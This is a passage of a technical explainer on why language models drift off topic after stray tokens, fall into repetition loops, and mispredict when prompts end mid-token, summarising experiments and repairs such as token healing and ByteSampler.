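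*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) also raises the possibility that a real model switches abruptly from one concept to another instead of averaging over them. If so, the text could still drift, but the gradual change calculated in the *John* example would be wrong.

### One extra token in a translation

The closest controlled experiments come from machine translation. A translation model has two inputs, the source sentence and the part of the translation it has generated so far. Because the source fixes the content, researchers can tell when a translation has nothing to do with it, which they call a hallucination. An open-ended model has no separate source, so only the prompt sets the subject, and many continuations are acceptable. Most translation experiments also put the extra token in the source, so the text the model continues doesn't contain it.

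*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018; usually cited as Lee et al.) introduced the test. According to *Hallucination*, an online summary, the researchers took German sentences that an LSTM model had translated acceptably into English and inserted one token into each. The tokens included common words, rare words and punctuation. The researchers counted a new translation as a hallucination if it shared almost no words with the old one.

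Inserted tokens could make the model hallucinate on 73 percent of the sentences with greedy decoding and 48 percent with beam search. A small transformer hallucinated about 15 percent of the time. The first two figures seem to count every sentence for which at least one insertion caused a hallucination, so the risk from a single random token would be lower. The best remedy was to add a perturbed copy of every training sentence to the data, but it helped mainly against the kinds of token and the positions used in those copies.

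In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) asked which sentences are vulnerable. They trained ten transformers on different random subsets of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs. They defined a pair's memorisation value as the average translation score of the models trained on it minus the average score of the others. A high value means a model translates the sentence well only if it trained on that pair.

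The researchers then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random others, and added each of 30 common words, one at a time, to the start of every sentence. Of the memorised sentences, 51 produced at least one hallucination, compared with 1 of the others. In the memorised group, 431 of the 3,000 insertions (14 percent) caused a hallucination, compared with 1 of 3,000 in the other group. The size of the gap depended on how they scored translations when measuring memorisation. With BLEU, 42 memorised sentences and 2 others produced hallucinations. When a translation had to match the reference exactly, the counts were only 8 and 4.

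This suggests a cause other than a misleading clue about genre. If the model has memorised a translation of one exact sentence but hasn't learned a general way to translate it, an extra word may stop it from finding that translation, and it can't produce another. The memorised pairs may be unusual in other ways, such as having loose or wrong translations in the data, so memorisation may not be the whole cause.

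### Medical advice from the Koran

Unfamiliar text can cause hallucinations without any inserted token. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English models on medical text. Human judges found hallucinations in 1 to 2 percent of translations of other medical text, but in 33 to 35 percent when the text came from four unfamiliar domains (computing, law, film subtitles and the Koran).

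One Koran verse tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. The model translated it as "Do not drive or use machines", a standard warning in medicine leaflets. "Do not" is a reasonable start for the verse, and "drive or use machines" is a reasonable way to continue it in medical text. The document account would predict this for a model trained on only one kind of document.

Wang and Sennrich also measured the probability the model assigned to random medical sentences as translations of the non-medical ones. The correct translation was clearly more probable for the first few tokens only. After that, the words of both were about equally probable, so once an unrelated sentence had begun, the model was almost as likely to continue it as it would have been to continue the correct translation.

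They blame exposure bias for part of this, because the model may learn to rely too much on the words it has already produced and neglect the source text. They tested this with Minimum Risk Training, in which the model generates several translations and training favours those closest to the human one. The hallucination rate in unfamiliar domains fell from 35 to 29 percent for one model and from 33 to 26 percent for another. This drop makes exposure bias a plausible contributor, but most of the hallucinations remained.

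*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports the translation test most similar to putting a random token at the end of a prompt. The test inserted a placeholder for unknown words into the translation itself. When the model then hallucinated, it had made little use of the source sentence. An open-ended model has no source sentence, but it could similarly make little use of the earlier part of its prompt.

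These rates are out of date for widely spoken languages. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues tested translation from English into 31 languages by models with up to 12 billion parameters and by the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. The researchers misspelt words, changed capitals or inserted common tokens at the start of the English text. Average hallucination rates were below 0.3 percent for every model and group of languages. ChatGPT and the three main translation models produced no hallucinations for languages with plenty of training data.

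Part of the fall comes from the method, because Guerreiro and colleagues kept only the sentences that all the models translated best. Larger models did not reliably do better either. In languages with little data, the model with 12 billion parameters had a rate of 0.30 percent, compared with 0.08 percent for one a tenth as large.

### Irrelevant text in newer models

Later experiments put the irrelevant text at the start of the prompt, before a question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, asked GPT-2 XL and four Llama models simple factual questions, sometimes after an unrelated sentence and sometimes after a single random word, such as *Promotion*. Words that had appeared in the prompt became more probable as answers, often by a factor of 10 to 100, although their starting probabilities were tiny. Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment.

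The researchers regard the effect as mechanical copying, because the meaning of a random word can't explain why it becomes a likelier answer. In the Llama model they examined, the effect depended on 3 to 10 percent of the attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism. With those heads switched off, the model answered much as it did without the stray text. Copying is a rival to the document account, but the two are hard to separate here because real documents reuse their words, so a good model of documents should also predict that *Promotion* will come up again.

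Another of their examples fits the document account better. Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as *love* and *football*. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that Russia's main language is Russian, *Spanish* became one of its top answers. The added sentence made the prompt look like a list of facts instead of a travel feature, even though it did not contain the answer.

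Larger models are less affected by some kinds of stray text and more affected by others. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured entrainment in Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters and found the same pattern in the Pythia family. The effect of a false statement on the subject of the question was proportional to model size to the power of −0.33, while for random words the exponent was 0.22. A model ten times as large would therefore copy the false statement about half as strongly and the random words about 1.7 times as strongly. Both families are from 2023, and neither had instruction tuning.

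Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models and measured the probability of whole sentences. In one test, the prompt opened with an opinion on one subject, such as immigrant neighbours, followed by a question about another, such as the importance of family. The opening sentence made its own repetition more likely, but less so in larger models. In the Qwen3 family, it made each of its tokens about 50 times as probable on average in the smallest model and 28 times in the largest.

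But the stray subject's influence grew with model size. Liu and Chu also measured the probability of a sentence that gave the opposite opinion on that subject. The sentence was not in the prompt and did not answer the question, but its tokens became 1.5 to 1.8 times as probable in the smallest models of each family and 2.2 to 2.7 times as probable in the largest. This is the most direct evidence that scale can make topic drift more likely, although it concerns the probability of prepared sentences, not the text that the models would write. Yang and colleagues similarly found that larger reasoning models recovered less often from short unrelated passages.

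Instruction tuning helped more consistently on factual questions than on opinion questions. Liu and Chu put a sentence such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo. Averaged over several kinds of added sentence, accuracy fell by 14 to 32 percentage points in three base models and by 5 to 15 points in their tuned versions. On opinion questions, tuning made two of the three models steadier and the third less steady. Switching off 2 to 4 percent of the attention heads roughly halved the entrainment and raised accuracy after a stray sentence by about 4 points.

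### Drift over long texts

Drift is harder to identify in long generations. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) compared a model's internal states late in a very long text with those at the start. By 10,000 tokens, the cosine similarity had fallen to about 0.34, which the paper treats as a loss of the original context. A change to the decoding method slowed the fall. However, the task called for about 100 chapters, and a text that long should change its subject, so lower similarity doesn't necessarily mean the model drifted.

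*Projected Autoregression* (2026) measures drift by comparing the beginning and end of a text, and its score has a similar weakness. Every generation method scored above 0.88 after little more than 100 tokens, which is hard to interpret without a score for human texts.

People also leave their subject when they write, and may drift more than models do. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared how writing by humans and by models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 4, changes over time. The human writing changed more in meaning in roughly 70 to 80 percent of matched pairs. The models' writing usually changed more in word choice.

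Drift may level off in conversations. *Drift No More?* (2025) tracked how far models strayed from the user's original instructions over many turns and found that the drift settled at a stable level, which reminders lowered. Straying from instructions is not the same as changing the subject, but the result suggests that a long exchange doesn't have to keep getting worse.

### Is a plausible token worse than noise?

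Nobody appears to have tested the document account's main prediction by putting both kinds of token in the same place in the same prompts. The closest experiment is evidence against it. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022) took 200 Romanian sentences that a model had translated well into English and inserted either the common Romanian word *e* or a placeholder for unknown words. The meaningless placeholder damaged the translations much more, especially when it was near the start of the sentence.

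The result is weaker evidence against the account than it seems. *E* is common in every kind of Romanian text, so it is not evidence for another genre and should do little harm. The placeholder may have been a clue that the translation would be unrelated, because the model's training data were noisy and unknown words may have turned up mostly in badly matched sentence pairs. In one hallucination, the model cited an article of an EU directive instead of translating a sentence about a journalist founding a periodical. The same placeholder did much less harm to an Estonian model.

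That explanation is a guess made after the fact, and it shows a weakness in the account. Almost any result will fit the account if we can choose the document types and their probabilities after seeing the result.

There is limited evidence on the other side. In *Idea-Gated Transformers* (2025), a model continued "The bat flew out of the cave and hit the" with "ground" and then an encyclopedia entry on Batman. *Bat* is ordinary in that sentence but also common in another kind of text. However, the researchers picked such prompts to cause drift and did not compare them with noise. Reasoning models also seem to do worse with fluent reasoning about the wrong question than with random characters, but that comparison is between different experiments.

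A fair test of the document account would use pairs of tokens that have equally low probability after the prompt, one typical of another genre and the other meaningless. If the account is right, the genre-typical token should cause more topic drift. The test could also separate the account from simple copying. After *John*, copying would make the name come up again, while the document account also predicts surnames and job titles that appear nowhere in the prompt.

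## Why does the text sometimes end in a loop?

Each time a model repeats a phrase, it usually becomes more likely to repeat it again. This self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but not why it starts. Researchers have proposed several causes, most of which can produce a loop from an ordinary prompt.

### How repetition reinforces itself

In the prefix "I love oranges. I love", the words "I love" have already occurred once, followed by *oranges*, so the model can copy that word. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured this tendency to copy by giving a network trained on Wikipedia the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and comparing each token's probability with its probability in the first copy. One earlier copy was enough to raise the probability of more than 90 percent of the tokens. Further copies raised the probabilities more, until they levelled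 off.

The probability of repetition rose even for "sentences" of random tokens, but it rose faster and higher for sentences that were likely to begin with. Greedy decoding tends to produce likely sentences, so its output is especially prone to repetition.

Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, found the same effect in GPT-2's continuations. They gave the model the opening of a web article followed by one or more copies of an unrelated real sentence, then scored the continuation's overlap with that sentence from 0 to 1. The overlap was about 0.15 after one copy and 0.49 after three. For sentences taken from GPT-2's own loops, it rose from 0.45 to 0.89 between one copy and three.

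A small invented example shows the consequences. Suppose these are the chances that a model immediately repeats a two-token phrase:

| Times the phrase has occurred | Chance that it comes next |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 5 or more | 0.99 |

With sampling, the chance of going from one occurrence to six is 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 3 percent. A text that gets that far will repeat the phrase another 99 times on average. Without self-reinforcement, the chance of each repeat would stay at 0.10, and only one text in 100,000 would reach six occurrences.

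Greedy decoding gets stuck much sooner. If the phrase has a probability of 0.40 and its two tokens are equally probable, each token has a probability of about 0.63. Each is then the most probable choice at its position, so greedy decoding always picks it, and two occurrences of the phrase are enough to start an endless loop.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, measured how much the decoding method matters. They had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

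| Text | Share ending in a loop |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Beam search with 16 candidates | 28.94% |
| Top-k sampling (k = 40) at temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Top-p sampling (95 percent) | 0.36% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 0.22% |
| Human text | 0.28% |

Text generated with top-p sampling rarely enters a loop, but the sampling can make a loop impossible to leave. Cundy and Ermon used a limit of 95 percent, so once the next token of a loop reaches that probability, the sampler cannot draw any other token. This may be why the Toyota text repeated "Source: Quora" to the end even at temperature 1.

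### Why would a model learn to do this?

A model can learn to loop even when very few of its training texts contain loops. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trained a small transformer on walks through a graph. Each walk led from a start point to a junction and then down one of five paths to a goal. At every point, the walk went a step forward with probability 0.7 or back to the start with probability 0.3. They then replaced one training walk in 1,000 with a walk that went back and forth endlessly between the start and the junction. During a loop, the model's chance of turning back rose towards 1 if its training included these endless walks, but stayed roughly constant if it didn't.

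Bayes' rule explains the rise. An ordinary walk makes one round trip between the start and the junction with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and five in a row with probability 0.0004. A shuttling walk always makes all five. After five round trips, the prefix is therefore about 2.5 times as likely to come from a shuttling walk as from an ordinary one, even though shuttling walks are 1,000 times rarer. Some web pages also repeat one line many times, so a model trained on web text could make the same inference.

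### Words that follow many others

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020) instead attributes loops to words that are likely to follow many other words. A word's inflow is the sum of its probabilities after each possible preceding word. If *of* has a probability of 0.6 after *edge*, 0.7 after *part* and 0.2 after *south*, those three words alone give it an inflow of 1.5. A text can easily return to a word with high inflow, and may then repeat the words that followed it before.

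The theory's proofs assume that the next word depends only on the current one. Xu and colleagues object that this leaves out self-reinforcement, because *oranges* would then be equally probable after "love" whether the sentence had occurred once or fifty times.

The theory's remedy, which merges high-inflow pairs of words into single words, reduces repetition, but probably for another reason. Merging every such pair affects 31 percent of the words in the training data. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found that merging only the repetitive high-inflow pairs worked about as well, while merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs did not help. The paper concludes that repetition in the training data is the common factor.

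*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) checked the theory on 13 newer and older models. In 12 of them, at least one of the tokens where repetition settled was in the top tenth for inflow. But common words naturally have high inflow, and the inflow of these tokens was not unusual compared with that of others of similar frequency.

### Copying comes first in training

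A model may also favour repetition because copying is the first thing it learns. In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, Guan and Huang (2023) trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Early in training, about 90 percent of the time, the token it rated most probable was already in the prefix, even when the prefix was real text. It learned to predict new tokens only gradually. When its loss on unseen text stopped improving, which is when developers often stop training, it still predicted far too many repeated tokens.

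They then trained the same network on three versions of Wikipedia and counted loops under greedy decoding:

| Training text | Continuations that looped |
|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 60% |
| Random sentences strung together | 96% |
| Random sentences, with almost no shared words among any five in a row | 1.7% |

The last two sets are equally incoherent, so incoherence alone cannot explain the difference between 96 and 1.7 percent. The random sentences still shared common words, which taught the model to repeat. This fits the finding about repetitive training data, but the experiment used only 20,000 passages per set and a small network. Guan and Huang don't know whether the early preference for copying comes from the transformer, the loss or something else.

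### The parts of the network that copy

Attention heads known as induction heads can do this kind of copying. After "and copper and", such a head attends to the word that followed the earlier *and*, which is *copper*, and raises the probability of *copper*. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), individual neurons in the middle layers also detect repeated patterns, and others in higher layers amplify the copying.

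Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, asked whether every loop uses the same parts of the model. They gave Pythia-1.4b, a base model, the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences. With greedy decoding, 82 percent of the continuations repeated themselves. Mahaut and Franzon then wrote each repeated phrase twice as a second prompt, which made the model continue with the same loop.

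The two kinds of prompt led to identical text through different mechanisms. After ordinary prompts, the model's predictions had high confidence from the first repetition, and many attention heads contributed a little. After the copied phrases, confidence was low at first, and a few heads contributed most of the repetition while others reduced it. Two heads were important in both cases, but after ordinary prompts they became fully active only once the text contained two copies of the phrase. A loop may therefore start for a reason other than copying and then continue because of copying.

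Part of this contrast comes from the study's design. Mahaut and Franzon kept only the ordinary prompts that had led to loops and cut them just where the loop began, so the model was bound to be fairly confident there. The difference in attention heads is harder to explain this way.

Two 2026 studies altered models internally to see whether the loops would stop. One of them, *Qwen-Scope*, found features inside Qwen models that stay near zero in ordinary answers but rise sharply during endless repetition. Strengthening or weakening them changed how much the model repeated itself, so they are a cause of repetition. Useful repetition depended on the same features, though the researchers had expected different ones. Suppressing these features in training could therefore damage the model's ability to repeat things when it should.

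*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied four instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models that loop on simple requests for lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 entries right, then answered "Volans" for entries 48 to 88. It looped in seven of eight attempts, even with sampling at temperature 0.7.

Reversing the effect of a single neuron stopped this model's loops on the prompts used to find it. The largest model needed changes to 1,062 neurons. On new prompts and fresh random draws, the changes cut the loops in all four models from 46 to 12 out of 384 texts. But the neurons that seemed to matter most varied from one loop to the next, and even for two loops from the same model and prompt, the lists of the top 100 neurons overlapped by only 10 to 20 percent. In one model, random changes of the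 same size did about as well as the chosen ones. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore do not claim to have found a universal loop circuit.

Self-reinforcement also has limits. Models asked to repeat one word many times often break off and write something unrelated. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the attention sink, the unusually large share of attention that models give to the first token of a text. The first attention layer marks the opening token, and a neuron in a later layer amplifies the mark.

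This mechanism fails on a long run of one word because attention takes a weighted average over the prefix. If the weights are even and a ten-token opening is followed by 490 copies of *poem*, the opening contributes only 2 percent of the average. The copies all contribute the same value, so the result is almost what the layer would compute for *poem* alone at the start of a text. The model then treats the copies as first tokens, and its predictions go wrong. The proof covers runs of a single token, so it does not directly apply to a loop that alternates between words, such as "Source: Quora".

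### Wrong tokens as the trigger

If exposure bias causes loops, the model should make mistakes first and then repeat itself. Chiang and Chen tested this on GPT-2 with prompts of 50 real tokens. Greedy decoding produced loops in about 93 percent of the texts, and sampling produced them in fewer than 1 percent.

They first checked whether the text before a loop was already unnatural. They compared the real continuations with 50 passages that GPT-2 had written before it started looping, and picked out GPT-2's version 78 percent of the time. RoBERTa, a network trained to fill in missing words, also assigned lower probability to GPT-2's early text than to real text.

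Chiang and Chen then looked at the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token, and counted how many states from real text lay close to each one. About ten tokens before the first repetition, the count fell below its level for real text. It kept falling when the comparison text was new to GPT-2, but first rose sharply when that text came from GPT-2's training data. They suggest that the network was processing unnatural text as if it had been trained on it.

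They conclude that exposure bias probably causes part of the looping. Their tests show that unnatural text comes before loops, as the theory requires, but not that it causes them. The "mistakes" were often vague or irrelevant sentences, which greedy decoding tends to produce anyway. Loops also appeared in 93 percent of the greedy texts, which left few without a loop for comparison. Guan and Huang also object that models overestimate repetition even after real prefixes, where they have made no mistakes yet.

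### Loops in reasoning models

Loops had become less common as models grew and instruction tuning improved, but they returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues gave nine such models problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, looped in 76 percent of its responses. The version with 32 billion parameters looped in 37 percent. Looping fell as the temperature rose, until it had largely disappeared.

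OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on harder problems. At temperature 0, it looped on 51 percent of the hardest problems and 13 percent of the easiest. Overall, it looped 30 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for QwQ-32B, the model whose reasoning it had learned to imitate. A perfect imitation would loop no more than the original, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in what the smaller model had learned.

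Their graph shows two ways in which such errors could cause loops. In the first, the right step is hard to learn and going back is easy. At the junction, the model hasn't learned which of the five paths leads to the goal, so it splits the 0.7 probability of going forward evenly among them, 0.14 each. Going back keeps its probability of 0.3, which makes it the most probable choice, so greedy decoding returns to the start again and again. With greedy decoding, the trained model reached the goal only 5 percent of the time, while choosing a path at random would have succeeded 20 percent of the time.

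In the second case, every path is equally good, but the model tends to repeat small errors in the probabilities it gives them. Pipis and colleagues trained another model on walks that picked a path at random and returned after a dead end. Each path should have had a probability of 0.2, but the model gave some slightly more, and the most probable path stayed the same on 80 percent of consecutive visits to the junction. Under greedy decoding, the model kept trying the same dead ends and reached the goal 44 percent of the time, compared with about 99 percent when it sampled.

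A higher temperature solves the second problem better than the first. In a version of the first task where the training walks also included wrong paths, the model at temperature 1 looped less but still had not learned the right step. It needed 67 steps on average, while a perfect learner would need 25.

Neither mechanism needs a wrong token to trigger it. Pipis and colleagues saw signs of both in real reasoning. In one case, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to sort a pair of letters. QwQ-32B made progress when it took over just before the loop.

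Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. They report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But their totals combine loops of digits with loops of sentences, and the two behave differently:

| Model | Loops of digits | Loops of sentences |
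|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| The same, 14 billion | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| The same, 32 billion | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 26.4% | 4.3% |

In both families, larger models had fewer loops of sentences. Loops of digits became more common with size in Qwen3 and followed no clear trend in the other family. Digit loops also persisted at temperature 1, and were about as common in models without reasoning training as in models with it. The best closed models in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, looped on about 5 percent of the problems when reasoning, almost always in digits. No model looped on more than 10 percent of the 2025 AIME problems, so the high rates are partly due to the choice of problems.

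According to Duan and colleagues, loops of sentences usually begin when the model can't solve the problem but doesn't stop. It returns to the same ideas in different words before it repeats any sentence exactly. Just before the loop, words such as *But* and *Wait* become more frequent and receive more of the model's attention. Once the loop starts, the entropy of the next-token distribution drops almost to zero. This describes the order of events well, but the growing attention to *Wait* could be a symptom of being stuck rather than a cause of it.

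Being stuck also seems to matter in the Gemma 4 lists. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed longer answers from the two larger models, the remaining loops were mostly of another kind, in which the model corrected itself for thousands of tokens over a fact it could not recall. A looser definition of a loop includes more of this behaviour. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counted failed attempts at the 2025 AIME in which the model kept returning to a line of reasoning it had already rejected. These made up 83 percent of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's failed attempts with greedy decoding and 48 percent with top-p sampling. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the shares were 52 and 38 percent.

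### How much does a random token matter?

Nobody appears to have counted loops on the same prompts with and without a random final token, so a link between the token and the loops is unproven. Text can loop without one, since GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4b looped in 74 to 93 percent of greedy continuations of intact prompts. Greedy decoding would be a poor way to measure the effect, because if 93 percent of the texts already loop, a random token can add at most 7 percentage points. Even a small increase would be visible in a large test with sampling, where fewer than 1 percent of texts loop.

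A random token could start a loop in at least two ways. First, it may leave the model without a clear continuation, and the survey on resource consumption cites a 2024 proposal that models repeat earlier text when they find no plausible continuation. Second, Niu and colleagues found that any word in the prompt becomes more likely to appear again, and a second appearance gives the copying heads an earlier occurrence to copy from. However, Xu and colleagues found that strings of random tokens reinforce themselves more weakly than ordinary sentences do, so a random token may not readily start a loop.

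The Toyota loop did not repeat its random token, *John*. If GPT-2 Large's looping rate of 0.36 percent applied to every 200 tokens, at least one of ten 1,000-token texts would loop by chance about one time in six. GPT-2 small, which wrote the Toyota text, probably loops more often than GPT-2 Large.

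## What if the prompt ends in a space, half a word or a token the model hardly knows?

A prompt can be off-distribution even when every character in it is correct, because the model learned from tokens, not characters. A tokenizer splits the same text the same way every time, so the model has seen most common words in only one form. If a prompt stops partway through a word, the tokenizer splits the fragment differently, and the model gets a token sequence that almost never led to the intended word in training. Xu and colleagues, in *Are you going to finish that?*, call this the partial token problem.

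### Half a word

In one example, the prompt ends in "natural language processin". After "natural language", a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters gives the single token *processing* a probability of 0.788. It gives the pair *process* and *in* a probability of 0.0000135, and then gives *g* only 0.002. The model is therefore about 30 million times less likely to produce "processing" as these three tokens than as one, although the text is identical.

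The low probability of *g* is correct as a prediction about tokens, because the pair *process* and *in* is strong evidence that the word is not *processing*. The model has learned a reliable rule, but in this case the rule gives the user the wrong answer. After a random token such as *copper*, by contrast, the model has little relevant training to rely on.

A longer prompt can therefore make the right word less likely. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* reports that OLMo2-1B, a small open model, assigns the token *world* a probability of 0.03 after "Hello". After "Hello wor", it assigns the remaining *ld* a probability of 0.0005, and greedy decoding produces "Hello worl,".

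### A space or a bracket

The usual advice not to end a prompt with a space has the same explanation. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so " eight" is one token. If the ferry prompt ends in "every morning at" plus a space, the space becomes a token of its own. Using the normal " eight" token would then produce two spaces, and "eight" without a space rarely followed a separate space token in training. In English, ending the prompt with a complete word and no space avoids the problem.

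Punctuation can cause it too. Lundberg and Ribeiro (2023), in *The Art of Prompt Design*, had a model continue a sentence that contained the example ["like this"] and ended in a second opening bracket. The model wrote *like this* without the quotation mark. The vocabulary had 27 longer tokens that began with a space and a bracket, including one with the quotation mark, and the prompt's last token made all of them unlikely. About 70 percent of the 10,000 most common tokens in the vocabulary they examined are prefixes of longer tokens, so mild versions of this distortion must be common.

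Chat assistants mostly avoid this problem because special markers separate the user's message from the answer. It matters more for base models and for code completion, where a programmer may pause in the middle of a name.

### Complete words that end inside a token

In some languages, even a prompt that ends in a complete word can stop inside a token. Chinese has no spaces between words, so tokenizers merge neighbouring words into one token, such as the phrase for "is a". German joins words into compounds such as *Eigelb* (egg yolk), which consists of *Ei* and *gelb*. One tokenizer splits it into *E*, *igel* and *b*, so a prompt that ends in *Ei* stops inside the token *igel*.

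Xu and colleagues measured how often this can happen with seven tokenizers. In Chinese Wikipedia text, 14 to 25 percent of word boundaries fell inside a token. A larger Chinese vocabulary did not necessarily help: Llama 3 has 4,301 Chinese tokens and Hunyuan has 45,131, but both had a rate of about 25 percent. In German, the rate was 3 to 8 percent for five tokenizers and about 37 percent for the other two. In code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation fell inside a token for every tokenizer except Gemma's.

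To measure the harm, they asked models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code and supplied the start of the repetition. In one condition, the supplied text ended at a word or punctuation boundary inside a token. In the other, they cut it back to the previous token boundary. The table gives the share of correct continuations, first for the prompt that ended at a token boundary and then for the one that ended inside a token:

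| Model | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 94% → 15% | 89% → 16% | 88% → 5% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 94% → 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not tested | 88% → 27% | 99% → 5% |
| OLMo2-7B | not tested | 85% → 22% | 99% → 7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | not tested | 97% → 18% | 100% → 4% |
| Mistral Nemo | not tested | 89% → 18% | 100% → 5% |

The drops range from 61 to 96 percentage points on a task that only requires copying. The prompt that ended inside a token was also the longer one, so it should have been easier to continue. In translation and code-writing tasks, where several continuations could be right, accuracy still fell by at least 30 points.

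The errors were small and left the text fluent. Models added a space, skipped a character or chose a near-synonym. In a Chinese sentence saying that a place "is an archipelago", Qwen3-32B went straight from the word for "is" to "archipelago", leaving out the word for "an". A measure of fluency or topic would not detect mistakes like these, but they can matter in code, where a missing bracket can stop a program from running.

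The loss of probability varied too much to be summarised as three orders of magnitude, as Xu and colleagues do. If their figures are natural logarithms, the right token became roughly 1,100 to 1,800 times less likely in Chinese, and about 40 to 740 times less likely in German. In code, the factor was about 900 to 1,900 for four models but only about 10 for Gemma. Yet Gemma had the largest fall in accuracy of all, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and a small loss of probability can be enough to change which token that is.

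Larger models in the same family did as badly or worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more thoroughly how their tokenizer splits text, so they give *g* a lower probability after *process* and *in*. If this is right, improving the usual training would make the problem worse. DeepSeek-V3's developers tried randomly splitting some tokens that contain several punctuation marks during training, but they published no test of how much this helped.

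### Token healing

Because the text is correct, a program can repair the prompt without changing the model. Token healing, described by Lundberg and Ribeiro, removes the prompt's last token and makes the model choose a replacement that begins with the removed characters. For "Hello wor", it removes " wor", including the space, and allows only tokens that start with those four characters, such as " world" and " work". The model picks one according to its probabilities after "Hello", and generation continues normally.

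The method removes only one token, which isn't always enough. In "natural language processin", it removes *in* but leaves *process*, so the model still can't use the single token *processing*. The method also needs direct access to the model. The Guidance software library therefore supports it only for models that run through two open-source programs, according to its documentation page *Token healing*.

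Removing more tokens helps up to a point. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* cut real documents at random characters and checked whether models predicted the next character. The last row is for an exact method, ByteSampler:

| Repair | English, OLMo2-1B | Chinese, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 32.8% |
| Remove one token (token healing) | 71.6% | 49.2% |
| Remove up to two tokens | 76.3% | 49.6% |
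| Remove up to four tokens | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 52.7% |

Removing four tokens may work slightly worse than removing two because the model often regenerates the removed text with an unusual combination of tokens, which is again off-distribution.

### Adding up every way to write the text

An exact method does not guess how much to remove. It starts from the definition of the probability that the user wants:

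P(continuation | prompt) = P(text begins with prompt + continuation) / P(text begins with prompt)

Each probability on the right is a sum over all the token sequences that produce the text. For "Hello wor", ByteSampler works in four steps.

1. It lists the token sequences whose text begins with "Hello wor", where only the last token may run past the end. They include *Hello* + *world* and *Hello* + *work*.
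2. It discards sequences that the tokenizer would never produce, such as *Hel* + *lo* + *world*. For byte-pair encoding, the most common type of tokenizer, checking each pair of neighbouring tokens is enough.
3. It multiplies the model's probabilities along each remaining sequence and draws one sequence in proportion to the result.
4. It generates the rest of the text in the normal way, since the sequence now ends at a boundary that the model chose.

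The token *world* has a probability of 0.03 after "Hello". If the other sequences that fit had a combined probability of 0.002, the method would produce *world* 94 percent of the time, compared with the 0.05 percent chance of *ld* in the unrepaired prompt.

Step 2 makes the method practical. Scoring every possible split of a 100-character prompt would require processing about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens. But the valid splits differ only in the last few characters, so ByteSampler needs 24.2 tokens on average, compared with 23.5 for an unrepaired prompt. The method is exact except that it ignores any probability the model gives to sequences the tokenizer would never produce.

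In the repetition test, ByteSampler raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 100 percent in Chinese, German and code, while token healing reached 99, 83 and 94 percent. ByteSampler also scored 100 percent with the other models Xu and colleagues tried it on. Copying is an easy task, but these scores show that the models were able to do it and that the way the prompt was split had caused their errors.

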